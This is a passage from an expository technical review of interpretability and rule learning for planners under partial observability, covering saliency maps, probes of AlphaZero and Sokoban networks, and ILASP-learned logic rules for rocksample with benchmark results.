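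Hidden states also make a network's decisions hard to read. Many POMDP policies are recurrent networks, which carry a vector of activations from one step to the next and update it with each action and observation. The belief update has the same form, but Bayes' rule fixes what a belief means, whereas training only favours vectors that lead to well-rewarded actions. If the best action is the same at a belief of 0.8 and at one of 0.94, the network can merge the two and keep something like "sample this rock next". The vector then need not be a belief, and it may no longer contain the probability that would justify the action. LeTS-Drive avoids this problem because its network receives a short window of traffic, and BetaZero avoids it because its network receives a summary of the belief.

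In a planner, the action also depends on the search. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games, so even a complete account of its network would not explain a move where the search changed the network's first choice. The search also leaves a useful record. For the rover that is 65% sure of its rock, an operator could see that simulated futures beginning with a check returned more on average than those beginning with sampling. But in a planner like BetaZero, those averages depend partly on the network's value estimates at the edge of the tree, which are themselves hard to explain.

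### What explanation methods take in and put out

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. The survey also separates policies that are readable by design from explanations that people construct after training. Explaining an existing network requires the latter, and four methods are especially relevant.

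| Method | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A network and one input, usually an image | A heat map of the parts of the input that affect the output |
| Probe | Activations from many situations, with the value of a concept in each | A formula that predicts the concept from the activations, and its accuracy |
| Intervention | A running network and a change to its activations | The resulting change in behaviour |
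| Surrogate model | Situations and the agent's actions in them | A simpler policy, such as a decision tree, that imitates the agent |

### Saliency maps

A program can draw a saliency map by blurring a small region of the image, measuring how much the network's scores for the actions change, and repeating this across the image. Other versions compute the effect of tiny changes in each pixel or paint over whole objects. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used such maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. In 11 papers they found 46 claims that relied on them. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hardly testable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

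Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this type, using versions of Atari games that they could modify. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map may light up at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when it moves. But when the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right, so the tunnel alone could not explain the pattern.

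In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, often because it died early, yet the maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency never exceeded 0.28. A third hypothesis, that the agent pays more attention to nearby enemies, also failed. Saliency was at best very weakly related to an enemy's distance, both in ordinary play and when the experimenters moved the enemies.

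These tests cover two games and one type of network, so they don't show how often saliency maps are misleading. They do support Atrey and colleagues' advice to treat the maps as a source of hypotheses. In Amidar, the map highlighted the score display, but an experiment was needed to establish that the agent's play depended on it.

One problem is that blurring creates images the game would never produce. Altering a belief can likewise create one that is impossible. In BetaZero's summary, a rock with a 50% chance of being valuable has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a program raises the mean to 0.9 to measure its importance, the standard deviation should fall to 0.3. If the program leaves it at 0.5, the network receives an impossible belief, and its response may reveal little about how it treats real beliefs.

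### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so nobody had trained it to use human concepts. McGrath and colleagues looked for such concepts anyway. They took 100,000 positions from human games and computed the value of many concepts in each, from simple ones, such as whether a player has both bishops, to the overall evaluation of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. For each layer and concept, they trained a linear probe on the activations z:

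ĉ = w · z + b

Here ĉ is the predicted value of the concept. Training sets w and b to minimise the average squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero. A probe can recover a concept that can't be read from any single activation. In the example with the two rocks, multiplying p + q and p − q by ½ each and adding the results gives p.

McGrath and colleagues measured the probes' accuracy on new positions with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For Stockfish's overall score, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers of a well-trained network. The probes predicted many concepts better from inner layers than from the raw board, so the network had partly computed them. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Other concepts, many of them about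 pawns, were hard or impossible to predict.

The probe's errors were also informative. In each of the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score in White's favour, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation formula can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for them itself.

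A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have picked up something that is only correlated with the concept. They also studied the network without the search.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used both, and they looked for concepts that people did not already have. From AlphaZero's search tree they took the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it rejected. They then computed the vector v with the smallest total of absolute entries that satisfied

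v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ are the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those along a rejected one. The vector v is a candidate for whatever the preferred line has more of. (A reversed inequality finds things that the preferred line avoids.) Most candidates were of little use. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because these were not specific enough to AlphaZero's games.

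Four chess grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, four per concept, so these gains ranged from one to five more correct answers. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, and the final puzzles may have been easier, so learning the concepts may not explain the whole improvement.

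The result still makes it hard to argue that AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding. But the grandmasters learned from examples, and the concepts remained vectors without definitions. One concept seemed to combine improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's, but Schut and colleagues had to work out that description afterwards from the puzzles. Few planners have users who know their domain as well as a grandmaster knows chess.

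### Plans inside networks that play Sokoban

The most detailed explanations concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a model of the rules or a search program. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers per square.

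Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Across the whole board, the predictions formed a plan, with arrows that mostly connected boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve its plan.

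To find out whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers tried to change them. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. A probe has a vector of weights for each possible answer. They added the vector for "never" to the network's activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For the player's route, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. For the box's route, it worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. This is much stronger evidence that the agent acts on its plans than a probe's accuracy is, because changing the plan changed the agent's behaviour.

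In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a similar network and found that they could often read the plan without a probe. A channel is one of the 32 numbers per square, taken over the whole board, and many channels have a direction. If a "push right" channel is high at some square, the agent intends to push a box from there to the right. Of the 96 channels, 59 represented paths, 16 had other recognisable functions, such as marking targets, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 21. Erasing what the 59 path channels remembered from the previous step reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random selection of 37 path channels.

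The weights also show how a plan grows. Some copy a high activation from one square to its neighbour in the channel's direction, so paths lengthen forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where a box has two possible paths, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active.

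Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to get the network, which had trained on 10 by 10 boards, to solve a 40 by 40 level. Its long paths were unstable on much larger boards, so they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. This is a modest example of interpretability in the most demanding sense, where a person corrects a system by finding and changing the responsible part.

Sokoban is a favourable case, however, because the network's memory lines up with the squares of the board, moves have no random effects, and the player sees everything. Neither study shows whether a recurrent network in a POMDP stores anything like a belief. The same methods could test this directly in rocksample, where Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that each rock is valuable. A researcher could train a probe to predict that probability from the network's memory, then add the probe's vector for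 "valuable" to the memory and see whether the rover samples a rock it would otherwise have skipped.

### Surrogate models and unnamed features

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a network's choices without examining how the network computes them. In Saulières's survey, decision trees are the most common kind. They are easy to follow, but a person can understand one only if its conditions are meaningful to them.

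Qian and Zhao (2026) illustrate the problem in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. They trained agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man from images, which a network first compressed into 16 numbers. For each situation, they computed how much each number contributed to the agent's choice, using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one number to every possible combination of the others. They grouped situations with similar contributions into nine clusters, one for each action, and located a boundary point between each pair of clusters, 36 in all. They then recorded the agent's choice at each point and fitted a tree to these choices.

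One path through the resulting tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, and ends at action 7. Anyone can follow these steps and predict the action from the 16 numbers. But the features have no names, so you can't tell from the path whether the agent moved because of a ghost or a pellet. Meli and colleagues avoid this problem by learning rules from features that people have chosen and named beforehand.

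A surrogate also explains the agent only where both choose the same action. For a planner, it would have to imitate the search's final choice rather than the network's suggestion.

### From "hard to interpret" to "few guarantees"

HSVI's policy was already a counterexample to Meli and colleagues' "thus", and a very small neural network provides another. Let p be the probability that a rock is valuable, and suppose the network computes

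h₁ = max(0, 3p − 1), h₂ = max(0, 2 − 4p), s = 2h₁ − 3h₂ − 1

and the rover samples the rock only if s is positive. For every p up to 0.4, h₁ is at most 0.2 and h₂ is at least 0.4. So s is at most 0.4 − 1.2 − 1 = −1.8, and the rover never samples a rock that it believes has a 40% chance or less of being valuable. This is a proof about infinitely many beliefs, and it needs no account of what h₁ and h₂ stand for. The same arithmetic works for thousands of hidden units, although the bounds usually become looser with every layer, so that it may fail to prove something that is true.

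By contrast, POMCP's hand-written rule for rocksample is easy to read, but finding out how often it leads to a loss still takes a model of the sensor and a calculation, as it does for a network. The rule recommends sampling a rock if most of its readings are good. Suppose a rover starts with a 50% chance that a rock is good, then gets a single good reading from so far away that the sensor is right only 55% of the time. The rule recommends sampling, and the rover has a 45% chance of losing 10 points.

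Short rules are often easier to verify than large networks because they have few cases to check. This advantage comes from their size and form, so a computer can check the tree with unnamed features as easily as one of the same size with named features, as long as the property concerns only the 16 numbers the tree takes as input. A proof about the ghosts on the screen would also have to cover the network that produced those numbers.

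Reading a network also helps people decide what to prove about it. The Amidar experiments showed that an agent's play depended on the score displayed at the edge of the screen. An engineer who knows this can require that the agent's action stay the same when only the displayed score changes, and then test or try to prove that it does. Few people would have thought of this requirement without the finding.

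The Sokoban network has a subtler fault of this kind. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its path channels do not encode the length of a route, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 points for every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route tends to connect box and target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two. Someone who knows how the network chooses a route knows where to look for this weakness, which a high score on ordinary levels would not have revealed.

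Such an explanation is still far from a proof. A guarantee for every possible level would also have to cover the 21 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could not label.

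## How are logical rules for planning learned from an agent's own runs?

Meli and colleagues name their features before learning begins, which avoids the unnamed features of Qian and Zhao's decision tree. They run a planner without any heuristic on a task many times and describe each belief in terms such as "the probability that rock 2 is valuable". A learning program then looks for short rules that reproduce the planner's choices, and these rules guide later searches, including those on larger maps. The method combines answer set programming, a language for facts and rules, with inductive logic programming, which learns such rules from examples.

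### Answer set programming

In answer set programming (ASP), a programmer writes down facts and rules, and a program called a solver works out what follows from them. The smallest unit is an atom, a statement that is either true or false. In rocksample, guess(2,70) means that rock 2 is valuable with a probability of 70%, and sample(2) means that the rover may sample rock 2. A rule consists of a conclusion, the sign ":-" for "if", and a list of conditions in which commas stand for "and". The 60% rule looks like this:

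sample(R) :- guess(R,V), V > 60.

R and V are variables, and the solver tries all their possible values. From the facts guess(1,50) and guess(2,70), it derives sample(2) but not sample(1). The two facts and sample(2) form the answer set, which satisfies every rule and contains only what the facts and rules support. A condition can also begin with "not". For example, "not sampled(R)" holds if the solver cannot derive that the rover has already sampled rock R.

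ASP can also express choices and preferences. The rule

0 {check(R) : guess(R,V), V ≤ 50} 2.

allows the rover to check up to two of the rocks whose probability is at most 50%. If two rocks qualify, there are four answer sets: neither check, either one alone, or both. A weak constraint ranks such alternatives by giving them costs:

:~ check(R), dist(R,D). [D@1, R, D]

Here the penalty for checking a rock is its distance D, so checking a nearer rock has a lower penalty. The number after the @ sign is a priority level, which matters when several preferences conflict.

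### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules from examples, instead of deriving conclusions from given rules as a solver does. The learner receives background knowledge (such as the range of each variable), a search space of permitted rules, and a set of examples. Each example contains a context (the facts that held at the time), the atoms that the rules should produce in that context, and the atoms that they should not.

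Meli and colleagues learn rules with ILASP (inductive learning of answer set programs), which looks for the rules with the fewest atoms that explain as many examples as possible. When a set of rules fails to explain an example, ILASP works out a condition that any set must meet to explain it. This eliminates many other candidates at once, so ILASP does not have to test every candidate on every example. A planner that relies on random simulations does not always choose the same action in the same situation, so short rules rarely explain all of its choices. ILASP therefore also reports how many examples its rules fail to explain.

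### Learning from one run with two rocks

Meli and colleagues illustrate the method on a 2 by 2 grid. The rover starts in one corner, with rock 1 to the north and rock 2 to the north-east. Distance is the number of moves along the grid.

| Step | Rock 1 | Rock 2 | Rover's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, distance 1 | 50%, distance 2 | Check rock 1 |
| 2 | 80%, distance 1 | 50%, distance 2 | Move north |
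| 3 | 80%, distance 0 | 50%, distance 1 | Sample rock 1 |

A program first translates each belief into atoms, a process called grounding. At step 1, it writes guess(1,50) for rock 1's probability, dist(1,1) for the distance to the rock, and delta_y(1,1) because the rock lies one cell to the north. Similar atoms describe rock 2 and the share of rocks sampled so far.

Step 1 then yields an example in which the rules should produce check(1) but not check(2). It also yields an example for each action the rover did not take, such as sampling, where the rules should produce neither sample(1) nor sample(2) in this context. The learner uses these negative examples to learn when an action is inappropriate.

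ILASP learns the rules for each action separately. For sampling, it might consider the rule that the rover samples any rock with a probability of at least 80%. But this fails at step 2, where rock 1 was at 80% and the rover moved instead. A rule about distance fits all three steps:

sample(R) :- dist(R,D), D ≤ 0.

Moving north takes two conditions. At step 1, rock 1 was to the north but only at 50%, and at step 3 it was at 80% but no longer to the north. ILASP therefore learns

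north :- guess(R,V), V ≥ 80, delta_y(R,D), D ≥ 1.

The sampling rule is short and fits the data perfectly, but it is a poor guide. Under this rule, the rover should sample any rock it stands on, however unlikely the rock is to be valuable. The rover never stood on a bad rock in this run, so no example contradicted the rule.

ILASP learns that a rock qualifies for a check if its probability is at most 50%. At step 1, this rule allows both checks, although the rover made only one. Meli and colleagues therefore add a pair of examples, one with each check, and mark the check the rover made as preferred. From this pair, ILASP learns the weak constraint shown above, which favours the nearer rock.

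None of these rules refers to the previous action, although the run could suggest a sequence such as "check, then go north, then sample". Meli and colleagues omit such sequences because each action changes the features. The check raised rock 1's probability to 80% and the move reduced its distance to zero, so the current features are enough to distinguish the three steps.

### How the rules enter the search

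In POMCP, the rules affect both the tree and the rollouts. Inside the tree, recommended actions get a head start like that of Silver and Veness's preferred actions, with an initial average return equal to the exploration constant c. In rollouts, the planner draws actions at random with weights that depend on coverage, the share of examples that an action's rules explain:

weight of action i = covᵢ if the rules recommend it, and the lowest coverage of any action otherwise

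Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities. Every action keeps a positive probability, so this is soft guidance and POMCP still converges.

In the two-rock example, coverage is 66% for checking and 100% for sampling and for moving north. At step 2, the rules recommend moving north and checking rock 2. Meli and colleagues list seven actions: four moves, two checks and sampling. Moving north has a weight of 1.00 and the other six actions 0.66 each. The weights add up to 4.96, so moving north has a probability of 20.2% and each of the others 13.3%.

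The paper instead gives about 16% and 12%. These cannot be the probabilities of seven actions, since 16 + 6 × 12 is only 88. They do add up to 100 with eight actions, which is the total if leaving the grid counts as a separate action, as Meli and colleagues count it elsewhere. But with eight actions the formula gives 17.8% and 11.7%. To get exactly 16% and 12%, the lowest coverage would have to be 75% rather than 66%. The difference matters little because the rules only mildly change the rollouts in either case.

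The formula also means that the rule with the lowest coverage has no effect on rollouts. A check has a weight of 0.66 whether or not the rules recommend it, so at step 1, where checking rock 1 is the only recommendation, the rollouts are completely random. In the full rocksample experiment, the rule for moving east has the lowest coverage, at 57%, so a recommendation to move east towards a rock affects the search inside the tree but not the rollouts.

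Meli and colleagues define coverage inconsistently. In the two-rock example it is the percentage of examples that the rules explain, but in the rocksample results they call it the percentage "not covered". The formula makes sense only with the first meaning, since the second would give the worst rules the most weight. *From POMDP executions to policy specifications*, an earlier paper by Meli, Mazzi and colleagues, also supports the first meaning, because it reports that their rules cover at least 73% of the examples. Even with this meaning, the 57% for moving east falls below that minimum, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

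The planner also simplifies how beliefs change within a simulation. It updates the rover's position as the rover moves, but keeps each rock's probability of being good at its value at the root of the tree. For example, the rules might recommend checking a rock when that probability is at most 80% and sampling it when the probability is at least 90%. If the rover stands on a rock at 80% and a simulated check returns "good", the probability feature stays at 80%, so the rules recommend checking again instead of sampling. The planner can still simulate sampling, but the rules don't guide it to do so. Meli and colleagues accept this because the planner recomputes all features before each real action, and they found no significant loss of performance.

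In DESPOT, the rules serve as the default policy, which provides the lower bound. This policy gives zero weight to actions that the rules don't recommend. At step 2, it moves north with probability 1/1.66, or 60%, and checks rock 2 with probability 40%. Every action is still available in the search tree.

### The rules from a thousand runs

For the main experiment, Meli and colleagues ran POMCP without a heuristic 1,000 times on a 12 by 12 grid with four rocks, using 32,768 simulations per decision, which took about 12 minutes. They kept the 492 runs with an above-average return. Each of the 8,487 steps in these runs gave one example for each action. ILASP searched about 29,500 candidate rules and finished in about 6 minutes on an ordinary computer.

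A high return does not always mean that the rover made good decisions. The rocks' values were random, so a rover could score above average simply because its grid had more valuable rocks. Selecting runs by their return therefore favours lucky grids as well as good decisions.

| Recommendation | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Make rock R the target | R is unsampled and either at most one step away or 70–80% likely to be valuable |
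| Move east, west, north or south | The target lies in that direction |
| Check R | R is unsampled and either a target at 50% or less, or at the rover's own position and at 80% or less |
| Sample R | R is an unsampled target at the rover's position and at 90% or more |
| Exit | At least 25% of the rocks are sampled, and some unsampled rock is either at 40% or less, or five to eight steps away |

When several rocks qualify as targets, one preference ranks them by distance and another by probability.

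In pocman, 460 of 1,000 runs had above-average returns and supplied 43,055 examples. ILASP took about 48 seconds to find a single rule: move in a direction without a wall if the probability of a ghost within six cells is at most 50%. The rule does not include food, although the probability of food in each direction was one of the available features.

### What a careful reader finds

The rocksample rules sensibly tell the rover to check an uncertain rock once it has arrived there, where the sensor makes no errors, and to sample only when it is nearly sure. But the rules also have faults, some of which the published explanations don't mention.

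One fault is that a distant rock qualifies as a target only if the rover is between 70% and 80% sure that it is good. A rover that is 95% sure of a rock six steps away gets no advice to drive there, although this rock is a better prospect than one at 75%. A reader can easily see this fault in the rule but can't tell from the rule what caused it. ILASP prefers short rules, so it presumably included the upper limit because it helped to explain some of the examples. Perhaps the rover sometimes knew of a good rock but first went to a nearer one.

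People can misread even a short rule, such as the exit rule. Meli and colleagues explain that the rover should leave when at least 25% of the rocks are unsampled, but the symbol num_sampled counts the rocks that it has sampled. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023), explains the rule correctly. At the start of a run, all the rocks are unsampled, so under the mistaken explanation a single rock six steps away would be reason enough to leave at once. The actual rule can't apply until the rover has sampled a rock.

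Neither explanation mentions that one unpromising rock is enough to trigger the exit rule. Suppose the rover has sampled one rock, considers another almost worthless, and is next to a third that it is 95% sure is valuable. The rules recommend both driving to the third rock and leaving. The other exit condition recommends leaving when an unsampled rock is five to eight steps away, even if that rock is almost certainly valuable. Both conditions require an unsampled rock. Once the rover has sampled all four, no rule recommends anything, although leaving is the only way to earn more points.

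The order of preferences is also easy to get wrong. According to both papers, the rover considers distance first and probability second. But the distance preference has level 1 and the probability preference has level 2, and in standard ASP the higher level takes precedence. Suppose the rover is one step from a rock known to be worthless and six steps from a rock with an 80% probability of being valuable. It would head for the worthless rock if the papers' explanation is right, and for the other rock if the levels follow standard ASP.

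Meli and colleagues use the rules to diagnose problems. They repeated the learning with random subsets of the 1,000 runs. With 80% of the runs, ILASP found the same rules as with the full set, but with fewer it sometimes found absurd ones. Under one rule learned from 40% of the runs, the rover should leave if some unsampled rock is at least 80% likely to be valuable. The rules learned from 20% and 60% of the runs guided the planners poorly. Meli and colleagues trace this to a rule that makes any unsampled rock a target if its probability of being valuable is at most 80%, so the rover heads for worthless rocks.

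The rules learned from 60% of the runs have a more basic fault, which the paper does not mention. In the published list, a rock can become a target only if its probability is at most 80%, but the rover may sample a target only if its probability is at least 90%. No rock can meet both conditions, so these rules never recommend sampling anything. A solver could find this contradiction by searching for a belief under which the sampling rule applies.

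A rule can also seem more informative than it is. Mazzi and colleagues tested a task in which a robot has to reach a goal before its battery runs out but can only estimate the remaining charge. Their atom guess(L,V) gives the probability V, in percent, that the battery level is at least L. The learned rule recommends checking the battery if V is at least 20 for some level L of at most 4. They explain that the robot should check when its charge may well be low. But the battery level is always at least 0, so L = 0 and V = 100 always satisfy the condition, and the rule always applies. A reader could miss this by taking guess(L,V) to mean "at most L", which would make the rule sensible but contradicts the definition.

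Nobody could find faults like these by reading a network's weights for a few minutes. Even in the rules, someone has to look for them, know exactly what each symbol means, and try the rules on particular beliefs.

### What people have to supply

The learner can combine only the features that people give it. Meli and colleagues argue that supplying these features takes little expertise, because most of them already appear in the definition of the task. A rocksample model, for example, must include distances and probabilities, and naming them is easier than writing a good policy.

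The atom target(R) is an exception because it appears nowhere in the definition of rocksample. ILASP cannot invent new concepts, so Meli and colleagues added it by hand. They split each run at the points where the rover sampled a rock and treated that rock as the target of every step in the segment leading up to it. This assumes that the rover was heading for that rock throughout the segment, even if it first checked two other rocks and then switched targets. Some other ILP programs can invent concepts but usually can't learn preferences.

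People also choose how finely to divide the probabilities. Mazzi and colleagues round them down to multiples of ten, so "80" covers everything from 80% to just under 90%. The 2024 paper allows every whole percentage. With whole percentages, a rover on a rock at 85% gets no advice, because checking ends at 80% and sampling begins at 90%. With rounding, 85% becomes 80%, so the same rule tells the rover to check. The distant rock at 95% is excluded in both versions.

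Features can also leave out information that matters. In rocksample, the rules use a separate probability for each rock, which is sufficient because the rocks' values are independent. If the values depended on each other, the rules would miss that dependence, as BetaZero's belief summary does, even though the rules' features are named.

The learned rules also have no memory. The belief already summarises the past, but a simple counter can still be useful. Silver and Veness's hand-written rule stops recommending checks of a rock after five, whereas the learned rules can't count checks. If the rover is next to a rock known to be worthless, that rock is a target with a probability below 50%, so the rules keep recommending another check. The hand-written heuristic for pocman also discourages changes of direction, which the learned rule can't do because it ignores the previous move.

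### Actions that last for several steps

*Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2025) extends the method to represent time in a limited way. A macro-action is a sequence of actions that a planner treats as a unit, and here it repeats a single action, such as "east, east, east". The method finds these repetitions in the good runs. The first step of each becomes an example for a rule about when to start the action, and the later steps become examples for a rule about when to continue it.

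The event calculus, a logic for events and their effects, connects the two kinds of rule. An action holds at time t if a start rule applies at t, or if it held at t − 1 and a continue rule applies at t. The planner can also calculate how each move changes the distances, so it can work out a whole sequence of actions in advance. POMCP then favours the first action of each sequence at the first step, the second at the next, and so on. DESPOT uses the longest sequence as its default policy. Neither planner has to evaluate the rules again until the longest sequence has ended, which saves computation.

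Veronese and colleagues dropped target(R) and used only features from the task's transition model. This partly closed the gap for promising rocks. The rules now recommend starting east towards any rock that is more than 70% likely to be valuable and lies to the east but not to the north, which includes rocks at 95%. But the rule for west applies only to rocks that are less than two steps away and below 90%. As a result, the rules recommend going to a rock directly to the west if it is 10% likely to be valuable, but not if it is 95% likely.

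This odd rule has a coverage of 99%, the highest of the four directions, probably because the rover seldom drives west. A rule that rarely applies gets most examples right because the rover did something else in most of them. A rule can therefore have high coverage and still give bad advice when it does apply.

In pocman, the extended method did learn rules that take food into account. They favour directions where the probability of a ghost is below 80% and the probability of food is above 40%, but they still cannot discourage changes of direction.

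All these methods learn the rules before the agent uses them. Meli and colleagues suggest that an agent could also revise its rules as it gains experience, and point to a version of ILASP that learns from a stream of data. Veronese, Meli and Farinelli explored this in *Online Inductive Learning from Answer Sets for Efficient Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2024). Their agent learns rules from each batch of experience and uses them to guide its exploration in the next batch.

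### Rules that guide the training of a network

Two methods from 2026 take logical rules from small versions of a task and use them to train neural networks more quickly on larger versions. One of the test tasks is DoorKey, where an agent on a grid must find a key that matches a door's colour, open the door and reach a goal. A typical rule recommends picking up a key if it matches the door and the agent is carrying nothing.

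Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add such rules to deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action. The agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one with the highest estimate, and ε falls during training. The rules change the random choices by giving each recommended action a weight of ρ and every other action a weight of 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8 and five actions, one of them recommended, the agent's random choices pick the recommended action 50% of the time and each other action 12.5% of the time.

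The rules also affect the other choices, because the method multiplies each value estimate by 1 + ε · w, where w is larger for recommended actions. The effect therefore weakens as ε falls, but in DoorKey ε never falls below 0.3, so the rules keep some influence until training ends. The multiplication helps a recommended action only if its estimated value is positive, since a larger factor makes a negative value lower. The test tasks have no negative rewards, but rocksample and pocman do, so the method would need changes for those tasks.

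Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, apply the idea to a method whose network gives each action a probability. The first of their two variants multiplies the probabilities of recommended actions by a factor of at most 2, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This can raise a recommended action's probability from 10% to at most 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. The factor falls to 1 during training, after which the rules no longer affect the agent's choices.

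The second variant changes what the network learns from the agent's choices, but not the choices themselves. It builds a reference policy that gives recommended actions more probability than the others. If an action turned out better than expected, an extra term in the training objective pushes the network to choose it more often, typically until its probability is 1.2 times the reference. For example, if the reference policy gives one recommended action 50% and each of four others 12.5%, the term can raise the recommended action to 60% but any other only to 15%.

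Veronese and colleagues write that their approach makes learning more interpretable and trustworthy. This is true of the rules used as advice, which people can read, but the trained policy is still a neural network. It may have learned to ignore the rules wherever other actions earned more reward, and readers can't tell from the rules where that happened.

### Other ways to learn symbolic policies

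ILASP searches for rules, whereas *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) learns them by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Each candidate rule has an adjustable weight, and atoms have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so small changes in the weights cause small changes in the agent's behaviour. The agent can then learn directly from rewards, without recorded runs from a planner. After training, people can read the rules with the largest weights, but these rules describe the policy well only if the other weights are close to zero.

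Program search learns short programs in a restricted language instead of rules. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma and colleagues first train a neural policy and then search for a program that behaves similarly. The network makes the search easier because the learner can compare each candidate program's actions with the network's instead of relying on rewards alone.

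Large language models can also write such programs. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) prompt a language model to write several heuristics as Python functions, test them on training problems and keep the best one. Their planning problems have no hidden states or random outcomes. Curtis and colleagues (2025) consider hidden states in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, but their language model writes the model of the world instead of the heuristic. It writes short programs for how states change and what the agent observes, and revises them when they do not fit recorded experience. An ordinary planner then uses this model, so people can read the assumptions behind a decision even though the decision still comes from a search.

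## Do learned rules plan as well as neural networks?

The rules that ILASP learned for rocksample have obvious faults. For example, they never recommend driving to a distant rock that is almost certainly valuable. But a planner uses a heuristic only to decide where to search first, so imperfect rules can still be useful. Meli and colleagues tested this in five sets of experiments, most of which compare learned rules with handwritten ones or with no heuristic. Only the last set includes a neural network.

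### Learned rules in POMCP

The first experiments used maps like those in the training runs, 12 by 12 grids with four rocks. Meli and colleagues compared four versions of POMCP. One had no heuristic, one used the learned rules only in the search tree, one used them in the tree and in rollouts, and one used Silver and Veness's handwritten rule in both. They varied the number of simulations per decision from 256 to 32,768 and ran each version 50 times at every setting.

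With the learned rules in both places, 1,024 simulations gave about the same return as 32,768 simulations without a heuristic. The time per decision fell only from about 1 second to about 0.1 seconds, because each simulation with rules took roughly three times as long. The handwritten rule did slightly better than the learned ones, perhaps because it limits how often the rover checks the same rock.

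The version that used rules only in the tree did significantly worse, so much of the benefit came from using them in the rollouts. This is surprising because the published formula changes the rollouts so little. With ten actions and the published coverage figures, recommending a rock check raises its probability from 10% to only about 14%. Either these small preferences add up over a long rollout, or the program follows the rules more closely than the formula suggests.

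The same rules helped on larger problems without any new training. With eight rocks on the 12 by 12 grid, 1,024 simulations with the rules again did as well as 32,768 without them. On grids of up to 24 by 24 cells, the learned rules were about as good as the handwritten one and clearly better than none. The table gives average returns for three planners on the hardest map, a 20 by 20 grid with 20 rocks, where the rover has 26 actions. A crude upper bound means the planner assumes the rover could earn 10 points at every step forever, which is worth 200 points after discounting.

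| Planner | No learned or handwritten rules | Learned rules | Handwritten rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP | 9.83 | 13.99 | 16.32 |
| DESPOT, crude upper bound | not reported | 10.18 | 12.81 |
| AdaOPS, crude upper bound | 0.03 | 10.81 | not tested |

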